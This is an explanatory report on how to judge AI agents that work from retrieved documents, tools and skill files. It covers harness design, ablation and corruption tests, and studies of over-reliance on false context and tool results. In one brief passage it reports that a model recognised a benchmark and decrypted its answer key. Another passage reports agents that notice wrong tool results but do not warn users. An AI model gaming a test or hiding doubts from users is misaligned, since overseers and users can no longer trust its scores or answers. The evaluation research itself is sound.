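# Judging the competence of AI agents that work from retrieved documents, tools and written procedures

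## What an AI agent works from, and what a test of its competence must show

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop in which it can call tools and act on the results. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. On its own it can only produce text, but as part of an agent it can search a company's files, query a database, change a program or issue a refund. Companies use agents for programming, research, customer service and operating office software.

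AI agents seldom work from training alone. They are usually also given documents, tools or step-by-step instructions, which may account for much of their success. A high test score can therefore reflect an able model, a good manual, or a search engine that happened to return the right page. Competence requires more than a high score. A competent agent succeeds reliably across a class of tasks, which includes choosing, checking and adapting the help it has, although philosophers disagree over whether success that relies on outside help counts as competence. To judge competence, an evaluator has to know what the agent worked from, then change those materials and see how the agent performs.

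### How an agent runs

The model keeps no memory of a job between calls. Each time software calls it, it receives one long text, the context, which holds everything the model can read while it works: instructions, a list of tools, the user's request and a record of the steps so far. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software assembles the context and sends it to the model, which replies with either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the context and sends the whole text back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. A single user request can take hundreds of tool calls.

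Every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) it can handle in one call, including its own output. Once a Codex conversation passes a set length, the software replaces the history with a shorter version. A policy page that the agent read early in a long job may then survive only in condensed form, which could explain why an agent breaks a rule it followed an hour earlier.

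The software that does all this is called the harness. It manages the context, the tools and any memory between sessions, and it retries failed calls. Usage varies. Bolin calls the harness itself the "agent". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" for what makes the agent run and "scaffolding" for the instructions, tools and format that the model works from, while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. It is least confusing to use "agent" for the model and harness running together because, as the Anthropic guide points out, that combination is what a test measures.

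### Five sources of one correct answer

An agent's success can draw on five sources. Parametric knowledge is what the model learned in training and can use without being shown it. Retrieved documents are texts that a search has placed in the context. Tool results are what a database, program or other system returns when the agent calls it. Written procedures set out how to do a kind of task. The fifth source, the harness, is the easiest to forget. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mainly distinguishes knowledge fixed in the model's parameters by training from knowledge the agent obtains while it runs. It describes the first kind as static and often weak in specialised or fast-changing fields.

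In a hypothetical case, a customer asks an electronics shop's AI support agent on 22 September whether she can return a laptop she finds too slow.

The model's parametric knowledge is enough to understand the question. The model has learned that shops set return periods and that the condition of the goods often matters, and it can add days to a date. It has also learned a default, that many shops allow 30 days.

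A written procedure sets the order of work. The shop's returns procedure has the agent look up the delivery date, ask whether the customer has opened the box, find the return period for that product in that condition, and count from the delivery date. If the customer reports a fault, the agent must switch to the warranty procedure. Jones observes in *Agent Skills* (2026) that an agent may know how to do a task and still not know a team's own process. A written procedure gives the agent that process.

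The order database returns a tool result showing that the order was placed on 1 September and the laptop was delivered on 9 September. The customer adds that she has opened the box. A search of the shop's documents then retrieves the returns policy, which allows 30 days from delivery for a sealed laptop and 14 for an opened one.

The harness has put today's date in the context. When the order database timed out at the first attempt, the harness tried again without calling the model. It also controls the agent's permissions: the agent can open a return but needs a member of staff to pay out a large refund.

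Fourteen days from 9 September is 23 September, so the customer has until tomorrow to return the laptop. If the agent had counted from the order date, it would have refused her. If it had never seen the policy and had used the 30-day default, it would also have said yes. On 25 September, the default would still allow the return, but the policy would not. A test made up of cases like the one on 22 September cannot distinguish an agent that reads the policy from one that guesses, however many such cases it contains.

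The returns policy is also a rulebook, a document that sets out what the agent must and must not do. A rulebook reaches the agent by one of the routes above, either because the agent retrieves it or because the harness places it in every context, so it is not a sixth source. Unlike a retrieved product review, which the agent weighs against other evidence, a rulebook is binding, and an agent that ignores the 14-day limit to please the customer has failed. The route can affect how much weight the text gets. According to Bolin, each item in the context in OpenAI's interface has a role, and the roles rank, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user and assistant. The same policy therefore has more weight as a developer's instruction than as text that the customer pastes in.

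Real systems divide the work in much the same way. *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026) describes an assistant for releasing software. A written procedure covers when to release and how to respond to a failure, a connected server provides live health checks and a way to undo a release, and the surrounding program decides on permissions.

### How the help reaches the context

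Retrieval means searching a collection or the web and placing the results in the model's context. In a common design, software splits the documents into passages ahead of time and computes an embedding for each passage. An embedding is a list of numbers, chosen so that passages with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. When a question arrives, the software computes its embedding and adds the few passages with the nearest embeddings to the context. Keyword search finds passages by matching words, and many systems use both methods. In an agent, search is often one of several tools, so the model decides when to search and writes the query.

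An agent that works from retrieved documents can give the same wrong answer for several reasons. The right passage may be missing from the collection, or the search may rank it too low. Splitting the document into passages may separate the heading "Opened computers" from the line "14 days". Or the model may have the right passage in its context but answer from memory anyway.

For each tool, the harness adds its name, its parameters and a brief description of its purpose to the context. To call a tool, the model writes a short structured text that names it and fills in the parameters, here an order number. The harness, not the model, executes the call and adds the result as more text, so a wrong delivery date enters the context in the same form as a correct one. Many tools now connect through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking agents to outside systems, but connecting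 a tool does not settle how to use it. Zhou and colleagues write that a tool specifies what can be done but not how, so a search tool comes with no guidance on when searching is better than relying on memory.

Skill files address that shortage. A skill file is a packaged written procedure, sold and studied under the name "Agent Skills". In practice it is a folder with a main text called SKILL.md and, optionally, scripts, reference documents and templates. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires the main text to open with a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024, which should cover both what the procedure does and when to use it. Loading then happens in stages:

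1. At start-up the harness places the name and description of every installed skill file in the context, at a cost of roughly 100 tokens each.
2. When the model judges that a description fits the task, the agent loads the full main text, for which the format's guidance is under 5,000 tokens.
3. The agent opens reference documents and runs scripts only when the work calls for them.

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) gives the example of a skill file for PDF documents. The instructions for filling in forms are in a separate file, which the agent opens only when it has a form to fill in. The agent can also run a ready-made script that extracts a form's fields without loading the script or the PDF into its context.

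Whether an agent uses a procedure therefore depends heavily on the short description. Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026) note in *GitSkills* that the model's choice is probabilistic, that no compiler or other automatic check verifies it, and that a vague description may stop a procedure from loading. The format's own example of a poor description is "Helps with PDFs." For the shop, "Helps with orders" would be about as bad. An evaluator who finds that a procedure made no difference should check the transcript, the full record of the run, to see whether the agent opened it.

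Even a file that loads may leave some decisions to the model. In *SoK*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) define a skill as a tuple S = (C, π, T, R). C is an applicability condition, which determines whether the procedure suits the present situation and goal; π is a policy that maps observations and history to the next action; T is a termination condition; and R is an interface with a name, parameters and return values. In the shop's procedure, the description supplies C and the steps supply π. But the file format puts no restrictions on the main text, and an author can easily leave T out. The model must then decide when the job is finished, so a success that seems due to the file is partly due to the model.

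Anthropic released the format in October 2025 and says it published it as an open standard that December, though Destefanis and colleagues date the open specification to October. Willison (2025) recorded that OpenAI had added it to the Codex documentation by 20 December. The latest adoption figures come from Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), which announced the standard's transfer to a body under the Linux Foundation and reported more than 70 agent platforms, 1 million published skill files and nearly 280 million installations. An independent count also points to very fast growth. In July 2026 Destefanis and colleagues found 3,797,117 SKILL.md files in 282,200 public repositories on GitHub, the code-hosting site, about half of them exact copies of another file in the set. *@skills* (2026) reports that a crawl in the same month found official collections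 from Amazon's cloud business, Google, Cloudflare and Stripe. None of these counts measures whether the procedures work, and developers copy them from one repository to another without formal review.

### Four moves an evaluator can make

An answer can agree with its sources without depending on them, so comparing the two doesn't establish what the answer rested on. Anthropic sketches such a comparison for a support agent that handles a refund. Graders check that the agent verified the customer's identity, that the refund was no more than 100, that the shop's records show it as processed, and that the reply agrees with the results of a policy lookup. These checks are sensible, but a guess can also agree with a policy. The laptop answer on 22 September would do so even if the model had not used the page.

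To establish dependence on a source, the evaluator has to interfere with that source and run the task again. The table applies the four ways of doing this to the laptop.

| Source | Remove it | Corrupt it | Replace it with an unfamiliar one | Make the agent find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric knowledge | Not practicable | Not practicable | Invented shop, product and rule | Does not apply |
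| Returns policy (retrieved) | Search returns nothing | 140 days in place of 14 | Period runs from the day the customer first switched the laptop on | Page sits among 400 others |
| Order record (tool result) | No order lookup | Delivery date in the future | Same data under new field names | Three lookups, only one with delivery dates |
| Returns procedure (skill file) | No file | Step that counts from the order date | Procedure for an invented trade-in scheme | File sits among 60 with similar descriptions |
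| Harness | Bare loop, no retries, no date | Wrong date in the context | Same model in another company's harness | Does not apply |

A baseline run repeats the task without the document, tool or procedure under study. The fall in the score measures what that source contributed in that set-up, not how good it is in general, because sources overlap. If the score does not fall without the policy page, the agent may have found the 14-day rule in the skill file, and the evaluator would have to remove both to find out. Removing a source can also make a task impossible. Nobody could answer the laptop question without a delivery date, so the correct response becomes a request for the date, and the answer key has to change. Anthropic advises that when a leading model never passes a task over many trials, the task is most likely broken. If this happens after a removal, the removal may well be the cause.

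Corrupting a source, unlike removing it, tests whether the agent checks what it receives. The error has to be one that the agent could catch. If the page gave 10 days instead of 14 and nothing else contradicted it, an agent that applied 10 days would have done what a careful employee does. But an agent could catch a delivery date in the future, or a 140-day period for opened laptops when sealed ones get 30. An agent that always falls back on 30 days will also reject the 140-day page and look careful, so each corrupted page should be paired with one that is surprising but true.

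Replacing the real policy with an invented one is as close as an evaluator can come in practice to removing parametric knowledge. A model can't have learned a newly invented rule in training, so an agent that applies it correctly must have worked from the document, though its ability to read and do arithmetic still comes from training. A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because unfamiliar rules are often harder to apply. The invented policy should match the real one in length and number of conditions, or the evaluator will confuse reliance on memory with difficulty.

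The last option is to make the agent search for the right help instead of supplying it. This tests whether the agent can select the right document, which a test with one relevant document already in the context does not. The score alone doesn't show whether an agent failed to find the procedure or found it and misapplied it, so the evaluator also needs the transcript or a second run with the right file supplied. Some tasks should have no suitable file. Anthropic recommends testing both the cases where a behaviour should occur and those where it should not, and without such tasks the test would miss an agent that always loads the nearest procedure, even when none fits.

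### Three claims that one score may seem to support

Suppose the shop's agent answers 90 of 100 return questions correctly with every source in place. Someone could conclude that the model can do the task, that this configuration can do it, or that this configuration will do it even when its sources are poor. The result supports these three conclusions to very different degrees.

The test result directly supports the claim about the configuration, at least for questions like the hundred in the test. The configuration is the combination of model version, harness, tools, documents and skill files. The evaluator has to record it, because a change to any of these means the claim must be tested again. Arize, a company that sells evaluation software, reports that an engineer at Anthropic saw a newer model apparently outperform an older one, but much of the gain disappeared after he fixed a defect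 in the harness.

The claim about the model needs baseline runs and careful wording. The model can't supply this customer's delivery date on its own, so a test can show at most that it can apply a returns policy when given the policy and the dates. Suppose the agent scores 64% without the policy page and the procedure, 26 percentage points lower than with them. If yes is the right answer to 60% of the questions, an agent that always says yes would score 60%. The model's own knowledge of this shop's rules would then account for very little of the 64%.

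The score of 90 doesn't show how well the agent works with poor help, because the help was good in all 100 cases. Testing that requires runs with missing, outdated, contradictory and hard-to-find sources, and a marking scheme that gives credit for asking questions, flagging a conflict and declining to answer.

It also contains the word "will", so it requires consistency. Because model outputs vary from run to run, Anthropic distinguishes two measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt at a question succeeds 75% of the time, independently of the others, then over three attempts pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%, and pass^3 is 0.75³, about 42%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can discard bad attempts, while pass^k suits a shop whose customers each get a single answer.

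However, two agents that both average 75% over many questions can have different pass^3 scores. An agent that succeeds three times in four on every question scores 42%, while one that always gets three quarters of the questions right and always gets the rest wrong scores 75%. Running each question several times tells the two apart. When an agent fails the same questions every time, one of the first things to look for is a rule missing from the documents or the procedure.

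## Testing how far an agent follows retrieved documents

An agent can misuse a retrieved document in two opposite ways. It can keep a wrong answer from memory even though the document contains the right one, or it can give up a right answer because the document is wrong. To measure both, an evaluator asks the agent each question in three separate sessions, once with no document, once with a correct document and once with a false one. The answers given without a document are the baseline for measuring how each document changes the agent's answers.

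Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *HealthContradict*, define a rate for each mistake:

- Over-reliance on parametric knowledge is the share of initially wrong answers that stay wrong after the model sees a correct document.
- Vulnerability to misleading context is the share of initially right answers that turn wrong after the model sees a false document.

Suppose two agents take a test of 200 questions. Without documents, agent A gets 120 right and 80 wrong. Given correct documents, it still gets 20 of the 80 wrong, so its over-reliance is 20/80, or 25%. Given false documents, it changes 48 of its 120 right answers to wrong ones, so its vulnerability is 48/120, or 40%. For simplicity, assume that correct documents never spoil a right answer and false ones never fix a wrong one. Agent B gets the same 120 right without documents but seldom changes an answer, whatever it reads.

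| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Right with no document | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Right with a correct document | 180 of 200 | 132 of 200 |
| Right with a false document | 72 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Over-reliance | 25% | 85% |
| Vulnerability | 40% | 0% |
| Accuracy over both document runs | 63% | 63% |

Agents A and B are equally accurate but need opposite fixes. Telling them to trust the documents more would help B and harm A.

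Repeating the baseline run shows how many answers change between runs for reasons other than the documents. A run with an irrelevant document of similar length is also useful, because extra text alone can make a model abandon an answer it knows. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues in which models disregarded their learned answer in over 60% of such cases.

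### Results on health questions

HealthContradict contains 920 instances built from 81 yes/no health questions, such as whether coffee can help people lose weight. Each instance pairs two web pages that support opposite answers, and experts supplied the correct answer with scientific evidence for it. The pages average 2,347 words. Zhang and colleagues tested mainly small open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, plus OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini. In two of the test conditions, the model saw both pages, once in each order. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the eight models.

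| Model | No page | Correct page | False page | Both, correct first | Both, false first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2 | 95.5 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |

Zhang and colleagues calculated the two rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and for Meditron3-8B, which is the same model with further biomedical training. Llama's over-reliance was 66.5% and its vulnerability 58.7%, against 38.3% and 31.9% for Meditron. One model can therefore do better than another on both rates. The two models were less than 3 percentage points apart on three standard medical question sets, so those scores would not have shown most of the difference.

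The researchers conclude that models fail more often through over-reliance on their own knowledge than through misleading pages. That is true of the rates, but they have different denominators. Meditron was wrong unaided on 17.6% of instances and stayed wrong on 38.3% of those when given a correct page, which is under 7% of the whole set. It was right unaided on 82.4%, and false pages misled it on 31.9% of those, or about 26% of the whole set. If correct and false pages were equally common, misleading pages would cause roughly four times as many wrong answers as over-reliance.

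Llama's accuracy fell even when it saw a correct page. On 15.3% of instances, it switched from a right answer to a wrong one after reading a page that supported the right one. Neither rate measures this, so an evaluator should also report how many right answers become wrong after the agent reads a correct document.

These figures are hard to apply to an agent in use. The correct answer is "no" in 73.5% of instances, and a model that always answered "no" would score 0% on vulnerability and 100% on over-reliance. The unaided answers come from only 81 questions, many of which count several times. Most importantly, the prompt that accompanies a false page includes an instruction to answer from the given context, so a model can resist the page's error only by ignoring its instructions.

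### When the document wins and when memory does

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the facts constant and changed the task. They counted an answer as a model's belief only if the model repeated it across differently worded prompts and rejected the alternative. They then supplied a passage that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. For example, if a model believed that a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible contradiction might attribute them to the gravity of Mars and the implausible one to a dance party.

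Conflict between a passage and a model's beliefs barely affected tasks that only required copying a sentence, but it lowered every model's performance on tasks that required knowledge. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to answer only from the passage, it was about 31 points less accurate with implausible contradictions than with passages that agreed with its beliefs. When they told it to use only its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. It was evidently using passages it had been told to ignore, especially the plausible ones. The plausible passages were real texts whose answers the source datasets also accept, so the 33.7% measures how well GPT-5.2 followed the instruction, not how often it accepted a falsehood.

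Jeripity Venkata tested five newer models on 450 factual questions, most of them about films, books and other creative works. Each false document was a single sentence, such as one naming the wrong director. The table shows how often each model gave the document's answer, in per cent. The last two columns come from a separate run on 100 questions.

| Model | Document alone | After the model had given its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
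|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |

By default, then, the models nearly always followed the document. They kept to what they remembered more often once they had already answered, especially on well-known subjects. Claude switched to the document's false answer for 95.3% of the most obscure third of questions and 71.7% of the most famous third. The earlier answer had to appear in the conversation as the model's own turn. When the user's message told GPT-5.5 what it had said before, the model still followed the document 98.2% of the time. An evaluator should therefore present documents at the point where the agent would receive them in use, because an agent that drafts an answer before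 it searches may behave differently from one that searches first.

In *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect of fame in two older models, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They also found that larger models relied on memory more than smaller ones did. They could increase or decrease a large model's reliance on the context by adjusting its output probabilities, without retraining it. The two rates therefore describe a configuration, including its instructions, more than a fixed trait of the model.

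GPT-5.5 was much better than GPT-5.2 at ignoring the document, but the tests differed as well as the models, which may explain some of the gap. Jeripity Venkata's instruction warned that the document might contain errors, and some of the false sentences were absurd, such as one that named an Assyrian king as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Sun and colleagues had already found that GPT-5.2 resisted implausible passages much better than plausible ones. An evaluator who makes false documents by swapping names will probably overestimate how well an agent resists realistic misinformation. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that results from synthetic documents may not hold for real systems.

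The same conflict can distort grading, because evaluators often use a language model to grade free-text answers, and that model has parametric knowledge of its own. On 50 answers, Sun and colleagues measured a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.79 between GPT-4o and human graders, compared with 0.90 between the humans. In one case, the passage recommended motor oil for toothache. The tested model repeated the advice, as the task required, but GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. Sun and colleagues switched to multiple-choice answers, which avoid this problem, for every task except copying.

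### Separating the search engine from the model

In the tests described so far, the evaluator gives the agent the document. In actual use, an agent has to find the document itself, and testing this with a live search engine makes its score hard to interpret. Search results change from day to day, so two agents may work from different pages, and one may score higher because its search engine is better.

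BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web, has this weakness. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, replaced the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents for 830 of its questions. On average, each question has about 6 documents that supply the evidence and 76 chosen to mislead a search. With the collection fixed, the evaluator can change one part at a time:

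1. Change the search engine and keep the model. Replacing BM25, a keyword method, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which compares embeddings, raised GPT-4.1 from 14.6% to 35.4%, GPT-5 from 55.9% to 70.1% and the open model Qwen3-32B from 3.5% to 10.4%.
2. Change the model and keep the search engine. With the embedding method, the scores ran from 10.4% for Qwen3-32B to 70.1% for GPT-5.
3. Skip the search and supply all the evidence. GPT-4.1 then reached 93.5% and Qwen3-32B 83.3%.

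The third step shows that GPT-4.1 could read the evidence but usually failed to find it. The search engine was only part of the cause, because the model writes the queries and decides when to stop searching. With the same engine, Qwen3-32B averaged just under one search per question and GPT-5 nearly 22. The better engine raised scores by 7, 14 or 21 points depending on the model, so no fixed share of a score can be attributed to the engine. An evaluator should report the score for every combination of model and search engine.

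An agent's score also depends on how much of each document it can see. Chen and colleagues normally showed only the first 512 tokens of each result. When they let GPT-4.1 open whole documents, its score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

A collection of this size is much easier to search than the web. Adding nearly 10 million other documents lowered Qwen3-32B's score with the embedding method from 10.4% to 7.1%, although that method still beat keyword search. The researchers also kept only the questions for which an OpenAI model and human annotators could assemble complete evidence.

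The scores above are for models from mid-2025, but researchers still use the collection in 2026, changing a different part each time. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) replaces the search index with terminal commands that let the agent search the same documents directly. *CAFE* (2026) changes only the training of a 7-billion-parameter model, which raises its share of exactly matching answers from 4.4% to 7.7%. Chen and colleagues used a model to grade answers rather than requiring exact matches, so their scores are not comparable with these. *CORE* (2026) uses all 830 questions and a harder variant with 57 questions and a collection of about 553 million documents.

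### When the agent finds the test's own answers

Many test questions are on the public web together with their answers, and an agent with live search may retrieve them. Researchers call this search-time contamination. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. In the mildest, the search results include an address that points to the test, such as that of a dataset host or an exam-revision site. In the next, the agent opens a page with the question's wording or source passage but no answer. In the worst, the page contains both the question and its answer.

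Each level of leak has its own check. The address check looks for known patterns. The wording check measures the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question. The answer check uses another model to judge whether the page reveals the solution. Measured against human labels on one set of questions, the answer check found 83.3% of the leaks and raised no false alarms.

Leaks are much more common on some tests than on others. The researchers' main agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, retrieved answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a set drawn from Indian medical entrance exams. By their count, the share was about 3% for MedQA, which uses American licensing questions, and 2% for 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a newer and harder test.

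Leaked answers raised scores less than the leak rate might suggest. Wang and colleagues put the inflation at up to 4%. That matches the gap on Humanity's Last Exam between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on those without a suspicious address (20.8%), but the two groups may differ in difficulty. The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which can account for at most 2 percentage points. On MedMCQA, dropping every question with a retrieved answer would lower the score from 87% to about 85%, because the agent also got most of the other questions right. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored only 2 points higher with search (99%) than without (97%). Even the 97% may be inflated, because public questions can appear in a model's training data.

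Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists two BrowseComp scores that the company corrected after improving its detection. For the single-agent score, Anthropic marked three newly flagged answers wrong, which lowered it from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a multi-agent version, it flagged 11 answers, blocked the leaking pages and reran those questions. Eight answers were still right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. When Anthropic did the same for Claude Sonnet 4.6, only 5 of 11 flagged answers were still right, and the multi-agent score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

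Running the questions again is the fairer correction. Marking all 11 of Opus's answers wrong would have lowered its score by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24. These changes cover only leaks that the earlier detection missed, so they do not measure the full effect of contamination.

Blocking pages that display an answer may not stop an agent from finding it. According to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was taking BrowseComp and decrypted the test's answers.

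Wang and colleagues recommend a closed collection, private or newly written questions, and a full record of searches and visited pages. Limiting an agent to reputable sources does not replace these measures. Valyu Deep Research, which appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on the 100 MedQA questions but had a 78% leak rate on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. Leaks on PubMedQA are hard to distinguish from good research, because a careful person would also look for the article that answers the question.

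### When an agent should follow the document

On many tasks, it is unfair to penalise an agent for following a document. Retrieval exists because a model's memory is incomplete and out of date, and an agent that overrides what it retrieves defeats that purpose. For example, the electronics shop's policy page determines how long a customer has to return a laptop, and the model has no independent fact to correct it with. The same is true when a user asks what a contract provides. On such tasks, the evaluator should score agreement with the document and not use the vulnerability rate.

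By contrast, whether a treatment works doesn't depend on what a web page claims, so the value of following documents here depends on how often they are right. Let a₀ be the agent's accuracy with no document, a₁ with a correct one and a₂ with a false one. If correct documents help and false ones harm, retrieval raises overall accuracy when the share of correct documents exceeds (a₀ − a₂) / (a₁ − a₂). On the HealthContradict figures, that threshold is 39% for GPT-4o and 71% for GPT-4.1-mini. No share is high enough for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, because even correct pages lowered its accuracy. The formula treats all errors as equally serious, but in medicine some errors are more serious than others.

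Before deciding whether to follow a doubtful source, a good agent can check who published it, when, and whether it covers the case at hand, then look for a second source that has not copied the first. If a conflict remains, the agent should report it, say which source it relied on and, where a mistake would be serious, leave the decision to a person.

Current evidence suggests that models are unreliable at judging between conflicting documents. When GPT-4o was given both health pages, it answered correctly 94.5% of the time if the correct page came first and 81.1% if it came second, so it was not judging the pages on their merits alone. Sun and colleagues gave models two conflicting passages and expected them to present both answers. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 when the contradiction was plausible and 66.6 when it was not. A marking scheme that rewards agents for reporting a conflict should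 also penalize them for doubting a sound document. Otherwise, an agent that attaches a warning to every answer will score well.

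## Testing whether an agent notices wrong tool results

A database, search engine or program can return a false result without any sign of an error. To test whether an agent notices, an evaluator changes a tool's output before the agent receives it, then checks what the agent does with it.

An agent can follow a wrong tool result without having trusted the tool too much. People use calculators because their own arithmetic is worse, and an agent may call one for the same reason. A fair test therefore also measures how well the agent does without the tool and how often it flags correct results as wrong.

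### Corrupting three kinds of tool

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with three tools:

- Web search. The agents answered 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the search results so that they supported a chosen wrong answer. For a question about the German chancellor, the plausible version named Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. A second version gave "11", the right answer to a different question, and a third named "Teslan Fengrave", who does not exist.
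- A sub-agent, meaning a second language model that reports on a document. The agents had to summarise papers and novels from five-sentence summaries and never saw the texts. The plausible version replaced a main claim with a false one. The second version kept every true claim and added a false one.
- A code executor, which runs programs that the agent writes. The agents solved 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided every number the program printed by a factor fixed for that problem, and in half the problems they also reversed the sign. The factor was between 1.01 and 2 in the mild version and between 2.01 and 101 in the severe one.

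The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the final answer contains the planted error, counting only runs in which a tool returned that error. An answer that gave both the true and the false value without choosing between them did not count. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The table gives averages over the 14 models, in per cent.

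| | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without the tool | 54.7 | 28.8 | 85.3 |
| Adoption, plausible or mild error | 68.0 | 40.1 | 35.5 |
| Adoption, second version | 12.6 | 27.3 | 24.5 |
| Override, plausible or mild error | 56.4 | 26.8 | 33.5 |

The override rate is better evidence of misplaced trust than the adoption rate. An agent that adopts a false answer may not have known the true one, or may already have believed the false one. For example, a model with old enough training data could name Scholz without searching. The override rate largely excludes both explanations.

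The clearest case is arithmetic, where GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of the problems unaided but adopted the executor's wrong result on 60.2% of those it could solve. It could have caught the error by running a sum with a known answer, because the executor distorted every number in the same way. This override rate was much lower for Gemini 3.7 Flash (7.1%) and for Muse Glimmer, an open model from Meta (4.7%).

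In the search test, the agents had no comparable check. The rewriting removed the right answer from everything the search returned, so a second query only confirmed the first result. Trusting recent pages over memory is also sensible for facts that change, but the override rate stayed above half even for facts that never change. All 14 models knew without searching that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results.

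On four-choice questions about long documents, a false report from the sub-agent overrode 91.9% of correct answers. This is the highest rate in the study, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The agents couldn't read the documents themselves, and their unaided accuracy was only 40.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. Many of the overridden answers were therefore probably guesses, and an agent is right to give up a guess when it receives a report.

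A test that puts false text in the prompt can't replace a test with a working tool. Six of the models adopted 40.2% of wrong arithmetic results when the executor returned them, but 1.8% when the same results came in the user's message. For search, the rates were nearly equal, at 75.4% and 77.4%. Part of the difference in arithmetic may come from the instructions, which told the agents to use the executor.

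### Doubts that do not reach the user

Agents often questioned the wrong results they adopted. Two Qwen3 reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, expressed a conflict in 88% and 96% of the arithmetic runs in which they adopted a wrong number. These figures are generous because they include remarks about rounding and formatting. A measure without that problem is how often the models had written down the correct value, which was in 73% and 64% of the same runs. Only 12 of the 528 final answers warned the user.

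Across all the models, about 4% of the answers that adopted a false search or arithmetic result included a warning. The share was 1.5% without Muse Glimmer, which included a warning in about half of its search cases.

Yang and colleagues then added an instruction to the prompt and retested six models. The first figure in each cell is the model's accuracy when the tool was right, and the second is how often the model adopted the tool's result when it was wrong, both in per cent.

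| Added instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 / 75.4 | 68.1 / 39.0 | 99.8 / 40.2 |
| Compare results with your own knowledge | 90.9 / 67.6 | 63.7 / 29.3 | 100.0 / 31.2 |
| Verify conflicting results with more tool calls | 94.2 / 70.0 | 69.9 / 35.2 | 99.9 / 30.4 |
| Report conflicts to the user | 93.3 / 72.0 | 66.4 / 38.0 | 99.9 / 38.6 |

The instruction to verify was the best compromise because it lowered adoption of false results with almost no loss of accuracy when the tool was right. It helped least with the sub-agent and with search, where asking again returned the same false result. The instruction to compare lowered adoption further on those two tools but also made agents reject true results.

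Other remedies were less effective. Labelling false search results "Low" for reliability reduced their adoption from 75.4% to 70.3%. Further training had mixed effects. The largest reduction from training came when Qwen3-30B was trained to prefer answers that resisted a false result. This lowered adoption by 4.7 points, but it also lowered accuracy by 1.7 points when the results were correct.

The researchers also examined the internal activity of three models. A simple classifier could use it to detect, almost without error, whether the executor had returned a correct or a corrupted number. Adjusting that activity while the model wrote its answer generally lowered adoption, but the gains in accuracy were limited, and the strongest adjustment reduced accuracy even when the tool was right.

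### The missing baseline: a run without feedback

If an agent scores lower with a corrupted tool than with a working one, the tool may still be worth having. To find out, the evaluator has to compare both scores with a run in which the tool provides nothing. The value of a tool is then

V = success with the tool − success without it.

In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) changed only what tool calls returned, keeping the prompt, the available actions and the agent's loop the same. The agent received true evidence, misleading evidence or none. In the main misleading condition, every search returned a passage from a page other than the one requested.

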